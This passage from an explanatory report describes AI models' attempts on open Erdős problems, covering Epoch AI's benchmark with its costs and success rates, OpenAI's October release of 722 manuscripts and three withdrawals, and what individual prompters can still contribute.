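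Erdős asked three questions about how large Mₙ must become. Google DeepMind's Lean version of the problem records the answers to the first two. Gerold Wagner proved in 1980 that Mₙ is unbounded, and József Beck proved in 1991 that it exceeds some fixed power nᶜ infinitely often. The third is whether the values are large on average, meaning that M₁ + M₂ + ... + Mₙ exceeds n¹⁺ᶜ for some positive c and all large n. Beck's theorem does not settle this, because the large values it guarantees could be rare.

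The third question still appeared to be open in January 2026, and a one-page proof for the problem has since appeared. A model could easily produce a correct argument that only repeats what Wagner or Beck had shown. To prevent this, Shouqiao Wang's published workflow for GPT-5.6 lists the weaker results to avoid. Price used the word "full" for the same purpose. That was probably enough for #1196, which requires proving a single inequality, but it is less clear that it would be enough for a problem with three parts, two of them already solved.

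Wang's workflow also has the model search for counterexamples before it attempts a proof. Price allowed a disproof but let the model choose which to try first, and OpenAI's July prompt told the model to assume the conjecture was true. Searching for counterexamples first takes extra time when a conjecture is true, though a failed search can show which features of the problem a proof has to use.

### Epoch AI's count of failures

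On 1 August, OpenAI released ten proofs from an internal version of Astra, its next major model, but did not say how many attempts had failed. Willison reports that each proof cost less than $2,000. A month later, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presented a test that counts failures.

Bloom chose the problems from the 652 then open on his site. He looked for those that seemed most difficult and interesting, with no upper limit on difficulty, and required that a proof or disproof would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had produced it. The test has 68 conjectures from 65 problems, because two of the problems supply more than one.

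Each model had one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt, and had to write a complete proof or disproof in Lean. The models had no internet access but could use an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the conjectures, or 3 percent. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none, even though the Ultra version of GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture in July.

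The scores are imprecise because there were so few successes. The 95 percent confidence interval for two out of 68 (Wilson's method) is about 1 to 10 percent, and a score of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 5 percent. GPT-6 Astra also solved a third conjecture, #1, during the benchmark run, but Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it because that attempt cost $405 at the model's actual prices.

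They then gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets or a different setup. Over all its attempts, including the benchmark run, it solved five conjectures at least once:

| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| #74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| #126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| #1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
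| #548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| #571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem #1 dates from 1931, and Erdős called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of whole numbers in which different subsets always have different sums. Powers of 2 have this property, as in {1, 2, 4, 8}, but {3, 5, 6, 7} also has it, and its largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra showed that no fixed fraction works.

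The repeated attempts help separate luck from ability, as Arb's ten runs did for #1196. GPT-6 Astra solved #74 and #126 every time, so its two successes in the benchmark run were not flukes. It completed two to five attempts at each of 56 of the other 63 conjectures, 172 attempts in all, and solved none. Results evidently varied much more between problems than between runs. The unsolved problems may still be within its reach, since a model with a 20 percent chance per attempt would fail three times in a row about half the time.

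The gap between the 3 percent and the eight claimed proofs in Arb's ten runs does not show that models had become worse. Bloom picked the 68 conjectures because nobody, including AI users, had solved them, whereas people repeated the run on #1196 because the model had already succeeded there. He roughly estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre by August 2026. Adamczewski and Bloom name #90 (the unit distance conjecture), #146 and #183 as the most notable examples, but not #1196.

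The benchmark also requires a formal proof. GPT-5.4 Pro wrote its proof of #1196 in ordinary mathematical language, and a separate system put a version of it into Lean. In the benchmark, a model that finds a correct argument scores nothing unless it can formalise it within the budget. This can be a huge task. Epoch AI reports that the proof for the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages, while a Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep theorem missing from Lean's library. The proof of #1196 was easy to formalise by comparison. GPT-5.4 Pro was not among the five models tested.

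Other counts show that success rates depend strongly on the choice of problems. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a search by Tsoukalas and colleagues over the 353 Erdős statements then available in Lean in Google DeepMind's collection. The search resolved nine statements (2.5 percent) from seven problems, but unambiguously settled only four of those problems. In the second round of the First Proof project, at least one of four AI systems earned a passing grade on each of seven research problems out of ten. Mathematicians had already solved those problems but had not published the proofs, so the organisers knew that each had a short solution.

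As of 29 October, the benchmark's web page listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved. This count includes solutions from any source, human or AI, with any number of attempts and any budget, so it doesn't measure how well any one model performs. Many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI earlier that month.

### OpenAI's 4,000 problems

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an internal model, with solutions or progress on 372 of the roughly 4,000 mathematics problems it had given the model. The company said that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). This is the closest large-scale counterpart to what Price did.

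Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) analysed the release four days later in *On mass-produced math*. Gavin Leech had also supplied the details of Arb's runs on #1196. OpenAI classed 63 percent of the 372 problems as fully solved, which is about 234, or 6 percent of the 4,000. Another 27 percent were solved in special cases. Counting every kind of progress, the success rate is 9 percent of the 4,000.

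The 6 percent is up from the 1 to 2 percent that The Decoder reported in January for AI attempts on Erdős problems. The increase probably understates the improvement, because many of the early successes were on minor Erdős problems, while the October results include 90 from an AI-compiled list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics.

The results took an average of about three hours each of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000 per result. Price's model reasoned for 80 minutes on problem #1196. Most of these results therefore needed far fewer than the 10,000 agents OpenAI had used on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

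About 42 percent of the results came with a complete Lean proof, but when Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original questions. The rest needed people to check them by reading.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated the argument in one of them and a construction on which the other two relied. A complete Lean proof would have exposed such an error. Fourteen more proofs needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in frontier mathematics. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it reflects only errors found within a few days, and specialists could have read just a small part of the release in that time.

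OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the results. For the rest, nobody outside the company can tell whether the prompts resembled Price's 50-word prompt or the 700-word one from July, or how much mathematical advice they contained.

Some mathematicians objected to the approach. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that an independent advisory group, which OpenAI helped assemble, asked AI developers to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. OpenAI followed the group's advice on publication but refused to stop the tests, arguing that they help it develop better tools for science.

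### What is left for an individual prompter

For #1196, Price chose the problem, pasted it into GPT-5.4 Pro with some instructions, waited, and passed the answer to someone who could judge it. In October OpenAI did the first three steps for about 4,000 problems. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, the computing cost between $400,000 and $4 million. An individual with a subscription cannot work at that scale, and has to use a public model on problems that a company may already have tried with a stronger one.

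An individual is therefore less likely than in April to be the first to put a well-known question to a capable model, which was Price's main advantage. The wording of a prompt gives little advantage over other people trying the same problem. Models have succeeded with both a short request and a long plan for 64 agents, and no published experiment shows how much either prompt contributed.

Choosing the question still takes judgement, especially when the problem is vague, as #728 was, or isn't on any list. Adamczewski and Bloom note that their benchmark tests whether a model can solve problems, not whether it can find them. They quote Litt, who says that in his own research, discovering the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it. Price and Barreto needed to do little work of this kind on #1196.

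Individuals can also be more open than companies. Price shared his chat, so anyone can read the prompt and a summary of the reasoning. OpenAI provided these for fewer than 3 percent of its October results. People with access to a public model can rerun a prompt and report the failures, as Arb did with about eight and a half hours of model time.
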